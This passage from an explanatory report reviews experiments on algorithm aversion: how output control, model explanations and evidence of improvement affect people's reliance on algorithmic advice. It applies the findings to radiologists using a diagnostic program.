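Evidence partly supports stating the rates, since the 80% figure in the income experiment led people to follow more of the correct advice. The claim that adding the radiologists' own rates would help them judge when to follow the program is an inference. The length of each part is also a guess.

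The second part includes three scarred scans that the program misread, each paired with a similar unscarred scan that it read correctly. Three more scarred scans that it read correctly show that scarring doesn't always cause an error. The tenth is a misread scan with nothing unusual about it, included so that the radiologist doesn't expect the rule to cover every failure.

In the test, each radiologist gives her own diagnosis, sees the program's, and then gives a final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the first answer and the advice agree, so the trainer needs scans on which they are likely to differ. If half of radiologists misread each of the 14 scans that the program gets right, each participant will have about seven chances to accept a correction. If five in six correctly read each of the six scans that the program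 gets wrong, she will also have about five chances to reject wrong advice. That is too few to judge one person, but 40 radiologists would provide about 280 chances to accept a correction and 200 to reject wrong advice.

The program is right on three of the six test scans that show scarring and on 11 of the 14 that don't. The hospital should count the two kinds of scan separately, because a radiologist who has learned the rule will reasonably reject some correct advice about scarred lungs. It should also give the same test to a comparison group of radiologists, chosen at random, who heard the same overall rates but practised on 20 ordinary scans and never learned the rule. If the trained group rejects more of the program's correct advice about lungs without scars than the comparison group does, the lesson has made them distrust the program where they had no reason to.

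## Do control over the output, explanations or signs of improvement restore use?

A hospital can also change the program, or how it presents it, instead of teaching radiologists about the program's failures. Researchers have tried letting people adjust an algorithm's output, showing them how it works, and showing them that it improves. Most of the experiments measured whether people used the algorithm more, which doesn't show whether they used it better.

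### Letting people adjust the forecasts

In the 2015 experiments, people had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. Dietvorst and colleagues later relaxed that rule. In the first of three new studies, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast the percentile scores of 20 real high-school students on a maths test. They had nine facts about each student and knew that a model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

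Some participants chose between the model's forecasts and their own, as before. Others had the same choice but could change the model's forecasts if they picked them, either by up to 10 percentiles for each student or by any amount for 10 of the 20 students. Study 2 repeated the task with 816 online workers and tighter limits on the changes.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tried the same idea on a different task. Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, from the weather and the time. The average was 190, and the model was typically off by 80. These are the shares who chose the model:

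| | No changes allowed | Limited changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, Study 1 | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles each), 73% (any 10 of the 20 forecasts) |
| Test scores, Study 2 | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |
| Bicycle rentals | 51% | 74% (up to 50 bicycles) |

People were about as likely to choose the algorithm when they could move its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could move them by up to 10. On average, they changed the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10 and 1.3 when it was 2. In all three experiments, people who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors, mainly because fewer of them relied on their own forecasts.

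However, none of these people had watched the model fail before they chose. They had only read its average error, with no matching figure for themselves. That may have been enough to put many of them off, since in the 2015 experiments, which used different tasks, most people who had no information about the models chose to use them.

Letting people adjust forecasts also makes them more willing to use forecasts made by a person. In a study with about 2,000 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's forecasts and others the forecasts of an earlier participant, and told both groups the same average error. When participants could adjust the forecasts by 5 percentiles, the share choosing the model's rose from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the person's rose from 21% to 41%. So people seem to want a say in any forecast they know to be imperfect, and giving them one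 would also make them more willing to use a bad forecaster.

### Did the benefit survive feedback?

Study 3 came closer to testing aversion after people see an algorithm's mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned 818 online workers to make ten forecasts by using the model unchanged, adjusting it by up to 10 percentiles, or adjusting it freely. Participants then learned how far off those forecasts had been on average and chose a method for ten more. They could use the model unchanged, use only their own forecasts, or adjust the model's forecasts, with a limit of 10 percentiles for some participants and no limit for others.

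Depending on the group, 11% to 19% of people went back to their own forecasts alone, and the rest chose a method that used the model. Of those who had adjusted the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had already used it unchanged. The people who had adjusted the model may have been more willing because they had come to think better of it. But they had also received feedback on forecasts they had helped to make, while the others had made no forecasts and so had learned nothing about their own ability.

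The result is encouraging, but everyone in the second round could choose some form of adjustment, so we don't know how many would have abandoned the model without it. Participants also saw one average for ten forecasts, which is probably easier to forgive than ten separate errors.

### What the adjustments cost

In the first round of Study 3, where chance decided who used which method, people who adjusted freely did significantly worse than the unchanged model. People with the 10-percentile limit did about as well as the model. These were the average errors in the second round, according to the method people chose:

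| Method | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

People chose these methods themselves, so better forecasters may have favoured some of them. But the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either free or limited adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment had smaller errors overall.

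Limited adjustments may have reduced accuracy only slightly even if people couldn't tell when the model was wrong. Suppose a forecast is 20 percentiles too low and someone moves it by 5 in a random direction. The error becomes either 15 or 25, which averages 20. If the forecast is only 2 too low, the error becomes 3 or 7, which averages 5. In general, the average error after a random adjustment is the larger of the original error and the adjustment. So small, uninformed changes do harm only when the model was already close, and this model was usually far off. If a program recommended drug doses accurate to within a unit, the same 5-unit changes could make them much less accurate.

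If people had been good at spotting the model's worst forecasts, those who could adjust by 10 should have clearly beaten it, but the difference between 17.9 and 18.2 could easily be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants often made the model's forecasts worse, and argue that this is worth accepting if it keeps people from ignoring the model altogether.

Bohlen and colleagues are more optimistic about people's corrections. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions, which they take as a sign that people can find and fix the model's shortcomings. But 165 people could see and change the predictions, so only about 40% of them beat the model. If they had all made small random changes, nearly half would have beaten it by luck. People who could adjust freely were off by 100 bicycles on average, about 20 more than the model's usual error.

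Giving people control over an algorithm's output increases their use of it, and improves accuracy when they would otherwise forecast unaided and do much worse than the algorithm. There is little sign that control makes people more selective about when they rely on the algorithm, and free adjustment didn't do so in Tse, Hanaki and Mao's share-price experiment either.

### Control over how the algorithm is made

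*The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* distinguishes outcome control, the power to appeal or modify predictions, from process control, a say in how developers build the tool. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, tested both with online workers. Letting people choose the training algorithm, the method by which a model learns from data, reduced aversion, but letting them change which facts the model used did not. The latter result fits Jung and Seiter's experiment, in which people still turned away from an algorithm after supposedly choosing its inputs.

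Giving people both kinds of control worked no better than giving them one. Cheng and Chouldechova only partly confirmed the benefit of outcome control, and they warn of problems in reproducing it. The bicycle experiment is therefore a useful replication, but the size of the benefit may vary widely between tasks and groups of participants.

### Clinicians can already overrule

A radiologist who decides case by case whether to accept a program's reading has as much control as the participants who could adjust freely, which is more than most participants had. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made the final decision themselves and still gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so a lack of control can't explain their under-reliance.

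The radiologist's freedom to overrule the program could be limited, as in the experiments, but such a limit is hard to apply to a yes-or-no diagnosis, which she can't adjust by 2 percentiles. The nearest equivalent is a cap on the number of readings she may overrule. In the earlier example with independent errors, a radiologist who was wary of all advice got 84 cases in 100 right. A cap of eight overrules, one for each disagreement in which she was right, would raise that to about 87 if she used them at random. But once she had used them up, she would have to accept the program's reading even if she could plainly see a tumour it had missed.

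Dietvorst and colleagues caution that tight limits may not help when the forecaster has important information that the algorithm lacks. Clinicians often have such information, so a tight limit seems a poor idea for most diagnoses. A limit might suit numerical recommendations better if clinicians could exceed it after a second opinion, but none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

The remedy may help more when a hospital is deciding whether to adopt a program. That choice resembles the one-off bet. Staff who expect to have to follow every reading may oppose a program that they would accept as advice, and in that case the hospital only needs to tell them clearly that they can overrule it.

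Showing people the model's forecast before they make their own also increases use, but it carries a risk for clinicians. In Study 1, some participants saw each of the model's forecasts first and could use it as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who forecast without seeing it. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that these participants anchored on the model's number, which protected them from very large errors. A radiologist who sees a program's reading first may also anchor on it, even when it is wrong. This may have happened to the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms.

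### Showing how the model works

If people reject algorithms because they can't see the reasoning, an explanation might work as well as control, or the two might work better together. Bohlen and colleagues tested this by using a model whose workings people can look at directly. It adds up a separate contribution from each of six facts:

predicted rentals = starting value + effect of temperature + effect of humidity + effect of wind speed + effect of time of day + effect of type of day + effect of weather

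Half of the participants saw a chart of each effect before they chose whether to use the model, and the other half saw no charts. A chart might show how the predicted number of rentals changes from hour to hour. The researchers combined the two chart conditions with the three levels of control: no changes, changes of up to 50 bicycles, and free use.

The charts made almost no difference to the choice. Of those who had to choose, 64% of people with charts picked the model, compared with 60% without them. People with charts had slightly smaller errors at every level of control, but chance could explain the differences:

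| Average error, in bicycles | With charts | Without charts |
|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Up to 50 bicycles | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Free use | 96.6 | 102.7 |

The charts also didn't change how effective control was. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed nearly 1,300 participants to detect a benefit as small as the one they observed, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit.

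If the charts improved people's use of the model by helping them correct its mistakes, the benefit should have been greatest among people who could change its predictions. Instead, the largest gap was among those who couldn't, although the gaps are too uncertain to compare with any confidence. The experiment did not separately measure how people treated good and bad predictions.

People saw the charts only once, before they knew they would have a choice to make, and nobody checked whether they had studied the charts. The charts also described the model in general and didn't show why it had made a particular prediction or whether that prediction was likely to be wrong. The notes in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, gave the AI's accuracy on the kind of case the person was considering.

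Explaining a single answer could have more effect, but not necessarily a good one. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded more students when it could argue for its answer than when it could only state the answer. A program that gives a radiologist convincing reasons for every reading may restore her trust but also make its errors harder for her to reject.

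### Watching an algorithm improve

Many people believe that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested whether seeing an algorithm improve would change how people used it. In their experiment, 452 American online workers imagined running a call centre and estimated how many calls would come in on a given day. After eight practice rounds, participants made one estimate for a bonus, saw an adviser's estimate, and could revise their own.

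Some participants practised alone and met the adviser only in the final round. The others saw its estimates and the true numbers throughout. For half of these, the adviser's error stayed between about 4.5% and 6.3%. For the rest, it started at 12% and fell to 4.5%. The improving adviser was therefore less accurate over the whole of practice (6.3% against 5.5%), but both had the same error in the last practice round. The researchers described the adviser either as prediction software or as an industry expert. These are the average weights of advice in the final round:

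| | Software | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen before | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Seen, not improving | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Seen, improving | 0.64 | 0.55 |

This experiment reproduced the unequal reaction to software and human errors that Leffrang and colleagues didn't find. People who had seen the steady software err gave it much less weight than people who hadn't, but seeing a human expert with an identical record err didn't reduce the weight people gave the expert. Improvement restored most of the software's influence, even though the improving software had made larger errors.

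Berger and colleagues don't report whether the final estimates became more accurate, but we can estimate how much weight people should have given the advice. In a trial run of the task, people working alone were off by 5.5% on average, about the same as the steady adviser. When two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each should get a weight of about 0.5. People who had never seen the software therefore gave it too much weight, and people who had seen the steady version gave it slightly too little, so part of the apparent aversion was an overcorrection.

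People may have been right to give the improving software more weight. Someone who expected its next estimate to be off by 4.5% should have given it a weight of about 0.6 (5.5² ÷ (5.5² + 4.5²)), which is close to the weight people gave it. They may simply have been paying attention to its latest results. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same trend didn't increase the weight they gave the human expert.

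### Being told that an algorithm learns

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, report seven preregistered studies in which people read about an algorithm's learning instead of watching it. In one, 300 people chose whether a psychologist or an algorithm would assess someone's personality, with a chance to win a dollar if they picked the accurate one. When they knew nothing about the algorithm's record, 27% chose it. When they read that it was right 80% of the time, 51% did. The share rose to 66% when they read that it had been right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six months and 80% in its first year.

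If we read the periods literally, the improving algorithm was better by the end, although Reich and colleagues treat the last two records as equally good apart from the evidence of learning. Assuming a steady number of assessments, to average 70% over six months after 60% in the first three, it must have been right 80% of the time in the next three. To average 80% over the year, it must have been right 90% of the time in the second half. Someone who preferred it to an algorithm that was right 80% of the time may just have worked out that it had become more accurate.

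A later study avoids this problem. About 800 people read about either an art curator or an algorithm that picked works for an online gallery. Some were told that the share of picks that sold had risen from 55% to 60% to 65% in successive years, while others saw only a figure of 65% for two years. On a scale from 0 (prefer the curator) to 100 (prefer the algorithm), people who read about the algorithm averaged 41 when its record showed no improvement and 48, still just below the midpoint, when it did. Whether participants had a chance of receiving the picture made no difference.

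Changing the algorithm's label also increased its use. When 200 people could judge the quality of a painting themselves or leave it to "an algorithm", 44% left it to the algorithm. When it was called "a machine learning algorithm", 67% did. People had no information about its accuracy in either case, so there is no reason to expect that the new label led them to use it more wisely. The same label would presumably make people more willing to rely on a bad program.

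No participant in these seven studies received advice and then found out whether it was right. So the studies can't show whether people who believe an algorithm learns would follow more of its wrong advice, or whether they would still believe it learns after seeing it make a few mistakes.

### A medical program that doesn't learn between updates

Reich and colleagues suggest that companies can fairly use the "machine learning" label because nearly all algorithms on the market keep updating. Berger and colleagues distinguish more carefully between a system that learned from data before use and one that keeps learning during use. A developer may train a program on thousands of scans and then leave it unchanged until the next update. The program is a product of machine learning, but it doesn't learn from its mistakes between updates.

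Reich and colleagues' longer description of the label, that the algorithm learns more with each mistake, would be false for this program and could be dangerous. A radiologist who reports a tumour that the program missed in a scarred lung might assume that it has learned from the case, and check scarred lungs less carefully. The claim would restore her use of the program, but it would also give her a reason to follow the program's advice when it is wrong.

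The developer can still show real improvement from one version to the next. Suppose the old version read 900 of 1,000 test scans correctly, and the new one reads 930 of the same scans correctly. Reich and colleagues note that showing an improving record may suit only algorithms that have in fact improved, as this one has. The radiologist would also need to know that the model won't change again until the next release. We don't know whether occasional jumps would reassure people as much as the steady improvement in the call-centre experiment.

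An update can also make a radiologist's earlier training on the program's failures out of date. If the old version was right on half of scans with scarring and the new one is right on 90%, a radiologist who gets 70% of those scans right should now give its readings much more weight than before. If nobody tells her about the change, she will follow her training and keep rejecting advice that has become better than her own judgment. The hospital therefore has to update the training whenever the developer changes the program.
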